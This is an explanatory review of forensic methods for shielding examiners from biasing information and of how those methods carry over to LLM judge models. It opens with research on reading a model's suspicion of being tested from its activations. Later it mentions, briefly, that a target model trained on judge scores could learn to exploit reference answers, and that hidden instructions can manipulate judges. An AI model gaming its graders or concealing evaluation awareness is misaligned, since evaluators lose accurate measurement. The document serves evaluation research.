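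This is consistent with the advantage that Lek and colleagues found for the right text over a near miss. Their questions were mostly about broad properties of the input, such as its topic or tense, while Denamganaï's rival accounts differed from the true one in one or two details. Dingeto's audit also found the details to be weakest.

An overseer who has the conversation can check such details without a verbalizer. The texts would be more valuable for facts that the conversation does not reveal, such as whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this suspicion in texts about Claude Opus 4.6's activations even when the model did not mention it. The signs became more common when the researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested, and usually less common when they made the test prompts more realistic.

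Šekrst and Geld reply that these changes would also affect an internal state that only registers artificial prompts or a benchmark's format. The verbalizer's prior knowledge strengthens this objection, because if it has learned what safety tests look like, it could read "exam format" in an activation and write that the model believes it is being evaluated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the risk is limited because the verbalizer receives only one activation, which gives it little to infer from.

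Denamganaï also had judges determine whether a hint caused a target model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Researchers can verify this by running the model again without the hint. The judge's own knowledge can interfere here too, because a judge that knows the right answer may take any wrong answer as a sign of the hint's influence. Denamganaï therefore included test sets on which knowing the answers did not help. On these sets, the judges learned little from the verbalizers' texts, which never mentioned the hint. A linear probe could still detect the hint's influence in the activations, so the texts omitted information that was there.

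A linear probe, unlike a verbalizer, has no world knowledge to fill gaps with. Dingeto trains the target model to keep chosen facts easy for a probe to read, then uses probes to check what verbalizers write. In a 160-million-parameter model, a probe scored a true claim higher than a false one about 96% of the time, compared with 82% without this training. The check works only for facts the developers chose in advance, and it shows that the model stores a fact but not whether the model uses it.

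## How do forensic laboratories shield examiners from biasing information?

A forensic examiner's expectations can affect what they report, much as a judge model's knowledge can affect its grades. Much of an examiner's work is comparing a trace from a crime scene, such as a fingerprint or a DNA sample, with a reference sample from a known person. Traces are often smudged, incomplete or mixed, so examiners have to interpret them. An examiner who knows that the suspect has confessed may read an unclear detail as a match.

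The best-known error came after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, when FBI examiners concluded with "100%" certainty that a fingerprint linked to the attack belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a Muslim lawyer in Oregon. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) describes four ways bias could have entered. A computer search had already ranked Mayfield's print as similar. The examiners compared the two prints side by side before studying each one alone. They knew that Mayfield was on an FBI watch list. The colleagues who checked the identification also knew the first examiner's conclusion.

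### Showing fingerprint experts their own past cases

*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) used the Mayfield error to test whether a misleading story can change an expert's conclusion. Five fingerprint experts, with an average of 17 years' experience, agreed to be tested secretly at some point within a year. For each expert, the researchers found a pair of prints that the expert had judged a match in real casework about five years earlier. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed all five matches.

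A colleague then gave each expert the old pair and said these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The colleague told the experts to ignore this and judge only the prints. One expert again found a match. Three now said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

The study tested only five experts, and the story was unusually strong. It also had no comparison group of experts who saw their old prints again without a story, so some of the changes could be ordinary inconsistency. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint experts who examined the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10% of the time. At that rate, four or more changes out of five would happen about once in 2,000 attempts. Inconsistency alone is therefore unlikely to explain the changes, unless these prints were much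 harder than usual.

Dror and Charlton ran a follow-up the same year with six experts, milder information and a control condition. Each expert judged eight pairs from their own past cases. For half of the pairs, the researchers added information that pointed away from the expert's earlier conclusion, for example that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time of the crime. These are the numbers of conclusions that changed:

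| Earlier conclusion | With misleading information | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| No match | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

Experts changed four of 24 conclusions with the misleading information and two of 24 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All four changes made with the misleading information were away from a match. The only change from "no match" to "match" came in a control trial, so the misleading information never led an expert to identify the wrong person in this experiment.

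Five of the six changes involved prints that independent examiners had rated as difficult. Dror and colleagues had found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment with 27 students. Violent crime stories and photographs raised the share of "match" answers from 47% to 58% when the prints were unclear, but had little effect when they were clear. However, every student saw the violent material after the neutral material, so practice or fatigue could explain part of the increase.

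### A DNA mixture from a real case

Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, studied DNA, which many people regard as the most objective kind of forensic evidence. They obtained the records of a gang rape case in Georgia. One of the attackers had accused several other men in return for a lesser sentence, but state law did not allow this testimony without supporting evidence. The analysts helped provide that support by reporting that they could not exclude one of the accused men as a contributor to the DNA mixture from the victim.

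The researchers gave the same data to 17 analysts at an accredited government laboratory without telling them about the accusation or the plea deal. Twelve excluded the man, four found the evidence inconclusive, and one agreed with the original analysts that he could not be ruled out.

This is good evidence that interpreting a mixture is subjective, since all 17 analysts worked in the same laboratory and followed the same guidelines. The evidence of bias is weaker. Only two analysts had worked on the original case, according to the science magazine BlueSci (2012), and they may have differed from the 17 in ways besides knowing the story. One of the 17 also reached the same conclusion as those two without hearing the story. Dror and Hampikian acknowledge that firm conclusions are hard to draw from real casework, and they limit their claim to difficult samples such as mixtures, which leave much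 more to interpret than a complete profile from one person.

The 17 analysts also received the suspects' DNA profiles together with the mixture. The experiment tests only the effect of knowing the case's background, so it can't show whether analysts would do better if they interpreted the mixture before seeing any suspect's profile.

### Is the evidence strong enough to act on?

*Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) proposed that DNA laboratories change the order in which analysts receive information. Jeffrey Wells, a biologist, sympathized but objected that nobody knew how often bias affected DNA results. He pointed out that without that figure, nobody could tell whether the new procedure had helped.

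Brent Ostrum, a document examiner at Canada's border agency, reviewed the eight studies that Krane and colleagues had cited in reply to Wells. Several had tested students rather than working examiners. In one of these, neither case information nor the presence of a suspect's print affected what 48 forensic science students observed in a crime-scene print. Another study found no significant bias among 180 mental health experts who assessed insanity pleas. Ostrum concluded that the problem might be important or trivial, and that laboratories should find out which before changing their procedures.

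Krane and colleagues replied that one of the student experiments was more relevant than it looked. Its 12 participants had trained as document examiners, and four were qualified to testify in court. Six saw handwriting from only one suspect and received potentially biasing information about the case. Of these six, four wrongly concluded that the suspect had forged three checks, one was undecided, and one correctly eliminated the suspect. The other six saw handwriting from three people and received no biasing information, and all of them correctly eliminated all three. The difference is striking for such small groups, but the experiment cannot show whether seeing handwriting from more people or the absence of biasing information prevented the errors.

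They also argued that when a mistake can send an innocent person to prison, those who deny the problem should have to prove their case. As evidence of the danger, they cited the one false match in Dror and Charlton's 48 trials. That match happened without any misleading information, so it is better evidence of inconsistency than of bias. Still, the experiments together make it likely that case information can change experts' conclusions about difficult evidence, though its effect on everyday casework is unknown.

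### Information that examiners don't need and information that they do

Dror, Thompson, Meissner and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, distinguish two kinds of biasing information that call for different treatment. One kind is irrelevant to the examiner's task. For example, a confession has no bearing on whether two fingerprints have the same ridges, so a laboratory can keep it from the fingerprint examiner permanently.

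Examiners need some information that can bias them. To compare a suspect's print with a crime-scene print, an examiner has to see both, but seeing the suspect's print may change how the examiner interprets the crime-scene print. The laboratory cannot withhold the suspect's print, but it can delay showing it. Delay is impossible if the trace itself contains the biasing information, as when a handwriting examiner has to read a threatening letter.

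Relevance also depends on the task. Quigley-McBride and colleagues note that the type of crime is very relevant to a bloodstain pattern analyst but not to a fingerprint examiner. A laboratory therefore can't withhold the same facts from every kind of examiner.

### The case manager

Case managers deal mainly with irrelevant information. The laboratory divides the work between two people:

1. The case manager reads the whole file and talks to the police and lawyers.
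2. The case manager decides which items the laboratory should test and how.
3. The examiner receives the items and only the information needed to examine them.
4. The examiner records a conclusion without having seen the rest of the file.

This arrangement partly addresses the objection that examiners may need the information a laboratory withholds. Krane and colleagues give the example of a DNA stain on a material that requires a particular extraction method. A case manager who knows about the material can choose the method, and the analyst who later interprets the profile does not need to know where the stain came from.

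Case managers can make mistakes too. If they wrongly treat a fact as irrelevant, the examiner may lack an explanation for something odd in the evidence. They may also reveal too much when talking to the examiner, so Krane and colleagues suggest an "information firewall" between the two roles. A case manager also cannot eliminate the risk of bias from the reference sample, because the examiner has to see it eventually.

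### Sequential unmasking for DNA

Krane and colleagues designed sequential unmasking for this problem. A DNA profile lists a person's alleles, which are the variants found at certain places in the genome. A mixture contains alleles from several people, and a weak sample may fail to show some of them. An analyst who has already seen the suspect's profile might explain a missing allele as a failure of the test, when the same gap would otherwise have been a reason to exclude the suspect. To prevent this, the analyst works in a fixed order:

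1. The analyst interprets the crime-scene sample alone. This means identifying the alleles, estimating how many people contributed, and judging how likely it is that the test missed some alleles.
2. The analyst writes down which alleles would include or exclude a person as a contributor.
3. The laboratory reveals the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there, such as the victim in a sexual assault. The analyst works out what the remaining contributor's profile could be and updates the written criteria.
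4. The analyst calculates how common people who meet those criteria are in the relevant populations.
5. The laboratory reveals the suspects' profiles, and the analyst checks them against the criteria.

The analyst commits to what would count as a match, and how much it would mean, before seeing the suspect's profile. Krane and colleagues point out that laboratories already interpret samples without a suspect when they search DNA databases for one, so the procedure is feasible.

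### Linear sequential unmasking

The 2008 procedure lets analysts change their first interpretation after seeing a suspect's profile, as long as they document the change. Dror and colleagues argued in 2015 that this was too permissive, because documenting a biased change doesn't prevent it. Banning all changes would be too strict, since a reference sample sometimes reveals a real mistake. Their version, linear sequential unmasking (LSU), allows some changes and restricts others.

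They suggest several restrictions. A laboratory could limit changes to a set proportion of the analysis, or let examiners add details but not delete any. It could also base the restriction on confidence. Examiners would record how sure they are of each detail before they see the reference sample, perhaps by marking it green if it is certain, yellow if it is less certain and red if it is questionable. They could then revise a doubtful detail fairly freely, but a change to one they had marked as certain would require a blind review by another examiner, or the laboratory could forbid it.

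Laboratories can also use the confidence record to identify cases at high risk of bias before the comparison. If most of the details are doubtful, several examiners can study the trace independently and then agree on an interpretation. Researchers can use the record to count how many confident judgments changed after examiners saw the reference sample. Dror and colleagues cite an FBI study in which an examiner who made a false identification had substantially revised the first analysis after seeing the reference print.

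### One case from first look to final report

In an invented burglary case, the burglar has left a fingerprint on a window, and the police suspect a man with two earlier convictions. The laboratory has a case manager and uses the confidence version of LSU.

1. The case manager gives the examiner the crime-scene print and mentions that it came from glass, because the surface can affect how a print looks. The convictions stay in the file.
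2. The examiner studies the print alone and marks 12 points where a ridge ends or splits in two. Eight are green, three are yellow and one is red. The examiner judges the print clear enough to compare and saves this record.
3. The case manager releases the suspect's prints.
4. Nine of the marks agree with the suspect's print. At one green mark and one yellow mark, the examiner had seen a split, but the suspect's ridge simply ends. The red mark has no counterpart.
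5. The examiner looks again and decides that a smudge made an ending look like a split at the yellow mark. The examiner corrects it, withdraws the red mark and writes down a reason for each change.
6. The examiner suspects that the green mark has the same explanation, but the laboratory's rule requires a blind review. A second examiner, who has not seen the suspect's print, also finds a split there, so the mark stands.
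7. With ten agreements and one firm disagreement, the examiner concludes that the comparison is inconclusive.
8. The report gives the conclusion, the original marks with their confidence levels, the two changes, the blind review and the time when the suspect's prints became available.

Without these restrictions, the examiner might have adjusted all three marks to fit the suspect and reported a match. The suspect's other links to the crime still matter, but weighing them is the court's job. If they also influenced the fingerprint result, the court would in effect count them twice.

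### The expanded version

Many forensic examiners do not compare a trace with a reference sample. Pathologists and crime scene investigators, for example, have to interpret many different kinds of information. Dror and Kukucka therefore introduced an expanded version of LSU in 2021, called LSU-E, which they also intended to make experts more consistent. It puts information in order according to three criteria:

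- Biasing power is how strongly the information could push an examiner toward a particular conclusion.
- Objectivity is how little its meaning depends on who interprets it.
- Relevance is how essential it is to the task.

Examiners start with information that is relevant, objective and unlikely to bias them. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024) gives the example of a forensic pathologist, who should examine the body before considering anything else.

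Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned the criteria into a worksheet. For each piece of information, a case manager or examiner gives three ratings from 1 to 5, explains them and describes how to limit any harm. The worksheet reverses two of the scales, so a high number always counts against the information. These are some of the suggested ratings:

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
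|---|---|---|---|
| Trace from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Suspect's sample | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Ranking from a fingerprint database | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

A laboratory might apply the worksheet to a database ranking like the one in the Mayfield case, where a computer listed prints in order of similarity. Quigley-McBride and colleagues recommend that one person run the search and shuffle the results before another person examines them. The examiner sees the ranking only after the first analysis, and must justify any change they make because of it.

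The ratings are less precise than they look and may overstate how biasing some information is, because they come only from studies that found an effect. The tables leave out the two studies Ostrum cited that found none. Quigley-McBride and colleagues let each laboratory decide how high a rating should be before it withholds the information from an examiner entirely, because cases and disciplines differ so much.

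### Blind re-examination

Sometimes an examiner needs the full context to do the work. *Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science* (2018) describes a solution for such cases. A second examiner, shielded from the biasing information, repeats the first examiner's key judgments, and the laboratory compares the two results. In the Mayfield case, the second examiners knew the first one's conclusion, so their agreement added little evidence that it was correct.

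Adding independent checks at the review stage changes a laboratory's routine less than shielding everyone from the start. *Contextual information management* (2018) describes how a New Zealand agency added such checks to its review of bloodstain evidence, aiming to disrupt existing work as little as possible.

If a laboratory sends only its matches for re-examination, the second examiner still knows that a colleague thought the prints matched. Including some non-matches would prevent this but require more work. Blind re-examination also cannot catch errors that both examiners would make because they had the same training.

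### Evidence line-ups

An examiner who receives one suspect's sample has reason to expect a match, even if they know nothing else about the case. Krane and colleagues cite a study of four crime laboratories in which more than 90% of results, on average, connected a suspect with the crime scene or the victim. An evidence line-up weakens this expectation. Somebody else places the suspect's sample among fillers, which are samples from people known to be innocent, and the examiner compares the trace with all of them without knowing which is the suspect's. If the examiner picks a filler, the laboratory knows at once that the result is wrong.

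*The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions* (2020) tested line-ups with 43 experienced fingerprint examiners. Some compared crime-scene prints with a single suspect's print, and others with a line-up of prints. Examiners with line-ups were more cautious, giving more inconclusive answers, but they also made fewer correct identifications. Line-ups may therefore cause examiners to miss some identifications. Because errors were rare, the experiment provides little evidence of how many false matches line-ups would prevent.

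The results for novices are more favorable. In *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias*, Quigley-McBride (2020) repeated an earlier experiment in which line-ups removed the effect of case information on novices' judgments of fingerprints. A second experiment suggested that laboratories could get much of the benefit by using line-ups only to verify results, so they wouldn't have to find fillers for every comparison.

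### Does sequential unmasking count as blinding?

Researchers disagree about whether linear sequential unmasking (LSU) is just a form of blinding. Krane and colleagues described sequential unmasking as an application of the blind procedures common in other sciences. Lockhart and Satya-Murti, in a review of ways to reduce bias, likewise equated LSU with blinding. Defenders of LSU objected that besides temporarily hiding the reference sample, it makes examiners document the trace first and work from the evidence to the suspect. Dror and colleagues themselves emphasize that sequential unmasking only delays exposure to relevant information that could cause bias, rather than preventing it.

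Under LSU, examiners do not see the suspect's sample while they analyze the trace, but they do see it when they compare the two. LSU cannot prevent their expectations from leading them to see a similarity during the comparison. LSU can only make it harder for them to reinterpret the trace. In a double-blind drug trial, the people who assess the patients do not learn who received the drug until they have finished. The success of blinding in such trials is therefore a good argument for the first stage of LSU but not for the second.

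The results conflict even for the first stage, the analysis of the crime-scene print. The study of 48 forensic students found that seeing a suspect's print did not affect this analysis, but Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite later research showing that a reference print can bias it.

### Does changing the order reduce bias?

There is little direct evidence that controlling the order in which examiners receive information reduces bias. The most relevant recent trial found no benefit, though its design made a benefit hard to detect. *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) defends this preregistered experiment, in which 308 laypeople used a standardized scoring tool and then made their own judgment of how likely an invented offender was to commit another crime. One group received only relevant information. The other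 two also received irrelevant information, either before or after they used the tool.

The irrelevant information biased the final judgments equally whether it came before or after the tool. Kukucka and Quigley-McBride replied that the trial was not a fair test of LSU-E, which excludes irrelevant information instead of postponing it. Oberlader and Verschuere answered that forensic psychologists have little guidance about what counts as relevant, and probably use irrelevant information often. Both points are reasonable. The trial did not follow LSU-E, but a laboratory that only postpones irrelevant information has no reason to expect protection from it.

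A more damaging objection from the critics is that every participant learned the correct score after using the tool. The researchers had hoped that delaying the irrelevant information would protect the scoring from bias, and that a more accurate score would then improve the final judgment. By giving everyone the correct score, they removed the main way the order could have helped. Both groups that received irrelevant information had seen it by the time they made their final judgment. The result shows that a correct score does not protect people from what they learn later, but it does not show whether the order affects the scoring itself.

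*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) adds to the evidence of bias but does not test a remedy. Participants compared an unknown offender's face with three possible matches from a computer search. They judged a face more similar to the offender's when they read that its owner had committed similar crimes or that the software had given it a high score, although the researchers had assigned this information at random. This result supports the advice to hide database rankings at first. All three possible matches were innocent, but 74% of participants identified one of them as the offender in one part of the experiment, and 57% did in another. These figures include mistakes that participants would have made without the misleading information.

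### Costs and use in practice

Krane and colleagues said that sequential unmasking costs virtually nothing. Changing the order of work may cost almost nothing, but case managers, blind reviews and line-ups all take staff time. A consultant who works alone has nobody to remove biasing information from the case file.

Laboratories have adopted these safeguards slowly. Quigley-McBride wrote in 2020 that none of the recommended remedies was in consistent use. In 2022, Quigley-McBride and colleagues reported that a growing number of laboratories used LSU, but they found few published accounts of how to do it. The ones they cite concern firearms, bloodstains and insects found on bodies. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) notes that the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on working from the evidence to the suspect, at least partly because of the official review of the Mayfield error. According to NIST's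 forensic glossary entry *Linear Sequential Unmasking (LSU)*, a standards body also included LSU in its terminology for document examiners in 2025. Its inclusion is a sign of acceptance but doesn't require any laboratory to use the procedure.

Some advice to laboratories goes beyond the evidence. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), a summary from a publicly funded research center, says that LSU-E is effective if analysts adopt it at any point in their work. Adopting it late could still help analysts document their reasoning or plan a blind review, but they cannot forget what they have already seen.

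The procedures also affect how much people trust the results. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite an experiment in which mock jurors gave more weight to an expert's testimony when they learned that the expert had followed procedures to reduce bias. That extra weight is justified if the procedures work. But if a laboratory follows them only on paper and the examiner has already heard about the confession, the procedures make a biased result more persuasive.

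## Which forensic safeguards carry over to judge models?

A laboratory can keep a suspect's confession from a fingerprint examiner by not passing it on. The same safeguard can remove biasing information from a judge model's prompt, but it can't remove what the model learned in training, such as Aristotle's dates. To deal with that knowledge, evaluators have to change the test items so that it no longer applies.

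Human examiners have prior knowledge too, such as a sense of how often suspects match. But a fingerprint examiner usually knows nothing about the particular suspect in advance, whereas a judge model may know the answers to most of the questions in a test.

### Context and trained-in knowledge

| | Context in the prompt | Knowledge from training |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A note that an expert wrote the explanation | Aristotle died in 322 BC |
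| Can evaluators see all of it? | Yes, by reading the prompt | No |
| Can they remove it? | Yes, by deleting the text | Not without damaging the judge's ability to read |
| How can they measure its effect? | Run the judge with and without it | Compare familiar items with items on which the knowledge is no help |

A note dating a text to 1950 can sway a judge only because the judge has learned something about old texts. Deleting the note stops the judge from applying that knowledge. But the judge also draws on its knowledge when it reads the question, which evaluators can't delete.

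The experiments with swapped reference answers showed that telling a judge to rely on the prompt only partly solves the problem. *Task Matters* (2025) similarly reports that when a GPT-4o judge disagreed with human annotators, it tended to follow its own knowledge over the supplied answer. Lee and colleagues suggest training judges on cases where the right verdict requires them to follow a reference they would otherwise reject, but *Task Matters* warns that a model that follows its context blindly is easier to manipulate with instructions hidden in the text. This is a particular risk in grading explanations, because the model being examined wrote part of the judge's prompt.

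The main forensic safeguards have these counterparts:

| Forensic safeguard | Version for a judge model | What it controls | Evidence from judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case manager | A filter removes labels, authorship, earlier scores and correct answers | Biasing context | Several experiments show that such context changes verdicts |
| Analysis recorded before the comparison | The judge records a prediction before seeing the output | Rereading the explanation to fit the output | One experiment on a similar procedure, with small judges |
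| Separation of the stages | Each stage runs in a fresh session | Influence from earlier stages | One experiment on finding errors |
| Blind re-examination | A judge from another model family repeats the work | Errors peculiar to one model | One experiment on finding errors |
| Evidence line-up | The judge matches an explanation to one of several outputs | The expectation that the output fits | Mostly analogy |

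In the experiments below, judges graded answers, stories, summaries, safety or software. None graded a target model's explanation of its own output, so applying the results to explanations is an inference.

### Filtering out labels

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six judges to choose the better of two texts. They used 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories, and attached an invented label to each text, such as "written by a human author". They then swapped the labels and measured how much more often the judge chose the first text when it had the more favorable label. These are the shifts for stories, in percentage points:

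| Judge | Written in 2025, not 1950 | Human author, not a language model | Educated author, not uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 |

Labels for the author's gender or ethnicity had little effect. With only 100 pairs, chance could explain the smallest shifts in the table but not the largest. The average shift was about 23 points for stories and 18 for factual answers. Labels may matter more when the standard of quality is vague, and an instruction like "rate how well this explains the output" sets a fairly vague standard.

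The judges' stated reasons rarely showed that the date labels had influenced them. On stories, four of the six judges never mentioned the labels. On factual answers, Gemma and Qwen mentioned the dates in 46% and 57% of cases, yet their verdicts shifted by 37 and 32 points. An evaluator who looked for bias by reading those reasons would have missed most of it, though the omissions are unsurprising because the researchers asked only for a brief reason.

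### Filtering out the consequences of a verdict

A forensic examiner may know that a prosecution depends on the result. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested how similar knowledge affects judge models. Three judges classified the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, first with a neutral prompt and then with each of three notices. The notices said that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently withdrawn, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

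The largest drop came from a DeepSeek-R1 judge with 32 billion parameters. It classified 33.1% of a set of subtly harmful responses as unsafe without a notice, but only 23.3% with the notice about release to millions of users, even though that notice ought to encourage caution.

The typical effect was much smaller. According to the paper's summary, unsafe verdicts fell by 2.2 to 3.5 points on average across two safety collections. But the paper's full results for those collections average out to a fall of only 0.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the judge and notice. On one of the collections, the Qwen judge became slightly stricter with two of the three notices.

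Gupta and colleagues also searched 4,560 of the DeepSeek-R1 judge's reasoning texts for signs that it had considered the notices, and found none. Their search terms included common words such as "consequence" and "production", which should sometimes appear by chance in discussions of harmful requests, so a count of zero may mean that the search didn't work. The evidence for the shift in verdicts doesn't depend on this search.

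A grader has no need to know what will happen to the target model, so evaluators can leave this out at no cost.

### What a filter can miss

Some evaluators already hide labels. *SGHA* (2026), which presents a system for finding research problems, used five judges from different providers. The judges did not see which method had produced each proposal, and the researchers consulted the key only after scoring.

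A judge can still identify an unlabeled explanation's author if it recognizes the style of its own model family, or if the explanation mentions the company that trained the author. A filter could paraphrase every explanation to disguise its style, but the paraphrase might add a missing step or lose a qualification, and the grade would then partly reflect the filter's changes.

Automated prompts can also contain information that nobody meant to include. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026), judges rated descriptions of film clips without knowing which model had written them. Like the human raters in the original study, they saw what kind of clip each description was about. An audit found that the prompt also gave the judges information the human raters never had. Evaluators can save and inspect a judge's entire prompt, whereas a laboratory can't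 fully reconstruct what an examiner has overheard.

### Does the judge need the correct answer?

As in forensic work, whether information is relevant depends on the task. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, measured what hiding the correct answer costs when the task is to grade accuracy. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters rated right and wrong answers from three question collections on a five-point scale:

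| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge does not see the correct answer | 3.91 | 2.32 | 1.59 |
| Judge sees the correct answer | 4.90 | 1.60 | 3.30 |

Hiding the answer halved the difference, which is a large loss for a judge that grades accuracy. But if the judge's task is to predict a target model's output, a filter should remove the correct answer, because it is not evidence of what the target model said, and showing it encourages the judge to assume that the target model was right. Removing the answer has limits, since the first row also shows that even these small judges could partly tell right from wrong without being shown it.

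Useful reference material can also introduce bias. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had six judges compare 1,056 pairs of responses, with and without a reference answer. The reference raised accuracy on ordinary pairs by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points. They then had a model rewrite the worse response in each pair to exploit the reference. On these altered pairs, the reference lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 4.5 points.

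DeepSeek-R1 had the largest loss, from 64.3% to 59.8%. The three judges trained to reason lost more on average than the three that were not, so reasoning did not protect them here. In a separate test on Olympiad mathematics, copying the style of the official solution made GPT-4o-mini miss 55% of the errors it had already found, compared with 8% when the solution was unaltered.

Ordinary target models may never write responses like these. But if developers train a model to get high scores from a judge, it could learn the same kind of imitation without anyone intending it.

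### Changing the item so that knowledge does not help

Evaluators can alter the items, for example by masking names, since filters cannot remove what the judge already knows. Suppose the judge sees the question "Did Person A use a device of type B?" and must predict the target model's answer. The explanation "Think about when he lived" is useless, because the judge cannot tell who Person A is. But "Person A died in 322 BC, and devices of type B appeared in the early 1980s" still supports "no". Masking could therefore distinguish explanations that contain reasons from cues that only prompt the judge to recall them.

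Masking a name fails if the rest of the text identifies the person. If an explanation says that Person A taught Alexander the Great, any well-informed judge will recognize Aristotle, and its knowledge of him can again affect the grade. Evaluators can ask a separate copy of the judge to guess the hidden names, then exclude the items where it guesses correctly.

Another method is to replace real facts with invented ones. Shuffling familiar facts may not be enough, because a model can still rely on what it associates with a name, as the shuffled version of PersonaQA showed. Made-up names with made-up facts avoid those associations, but success in explaining invented cases may not carry over to real ones.

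What the test measures also depends on which model sees the altered item. If only the judge sees it, the target model's answer still concerns the real Aristotle, and the test shows whether the explanation contains enough to predict that answer. If the target model sees it too, evaluators must collect a new answer and explanation, and the model may have reached that answer in a different way.

### Recording a judgment before the reveal

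Simulatability tests already resemble sequential unmasking, because the judge predicts the target model's output without seeing it. Rubric graders usually see the output and the explanation together. To follow the forensic order, a rubric judge would read the question and explanation, then record which output they support and how strongly, before seeing the actual output. Without that record, the judge can easily read support for the output into a vague explanation.

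The closest experiment is by Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*. Five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two summaries of the same document. In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both as paraphrases of each other, so neither deserved to win. There were five conditions:

- blind, with no labels
- "true" labels, which attribute one summary to a language model and the other to a traditional program
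- the same labels flipped
- a placebo badge that sounds credible but carries no information
- reveal-after, in which the judge decides with the flipped labels and then sees the "true" ones

The researchers compared three prompts. The first asks for a direct verdict. The second asks the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The third makes the judge write notes with quotations on the same four criteria, locks the notes, and allows it to score only from them. The ranges cover the five judges:

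| | Direct verdict | Criteria first | Locked notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared a tie when blind | about 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Changed the verdict after the reveal | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift toward a summary padded with extra words | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |

Locking the notes greatly reduced revisions. The judges also declared more ties, but this does not fully explain the reduction, because they declared many ties with the criteria prompt too and still changed most of their verdicts after the reveal.

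The experiment has no condition in which the judge decides again with the labels unchanged, so some revisions may come from being asked twice. Tapwal and colleagues also report the share of the change in verdicts that went in the labels' direction. For direct verdicts, this share was 100% with "true" labels but about zero with flipped ones. Judges that follow labels should move toward them in both cases, so both sets of labels may have pushed the judges toward the same summary. The share also does not measure how many verdicts changed, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

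The procedure also differs from linear sequential unmasking because the judge can see the labels while writing the notes. It tests whether locked notes resist a later change of labels, but not whether judges write better notes without seeing any labels. An early record also cannot prevent prior knowledge from influencing the judge, though it does show whether an error came before the reveal.

### A fresh session for each stage

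In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether a model finds more errors when it reviews work without seeing the conversation that produced it. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 items (code, documentation and presentation scripts) that contained 150 planted errors in total. Review in a fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session.

However, a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which did not differ significantly from the fresh session's score. An earlier version of the paper had reported a significant advantage, but Song later excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. The evidence therefore favors a fresh session over repeated review in the same session, but it doesn't show that a fresh session is better than a single review in the original one.

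A judge model that grades explanations should make its predictions with and without the explanation in separate sessions. Otherwise it can see its first prediction while making the second, and may be biased toward repeating or changing it. This conflicts somewhat with the forensic practice of keeping the first record in front of the examiner, but evaluators can store the first prediction outside the session and compare the two predictions with a program.

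Separate sessions can also help with long rubrics. Li, Wang and colleagues gave judges role-play dialogues with 20 distinct flaws. When the judges checked every criterion at once, they reported at most about 15. Checking one criterion at a time removed this limit, but the judges then reported one or two flaws even when there were none.

A fresh session removes the earlier conversation, but the judge keeps what it learned in training. Ten sessions can give the same wrong verdict for the same reason, so their agreement does not amount to ten independent confirmations.

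### A second judge that has not seen the first grade

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether an earlier grade sways a judge, as a colleague's conclusion may have swayed the examiners in the Mayfield case. In 192,000 attempted evaluations, eight judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt said that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers had chosen that score at random, always below the 4.0 needed for acceptance. These are the changes compared with a prompt that contained none of this:

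| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

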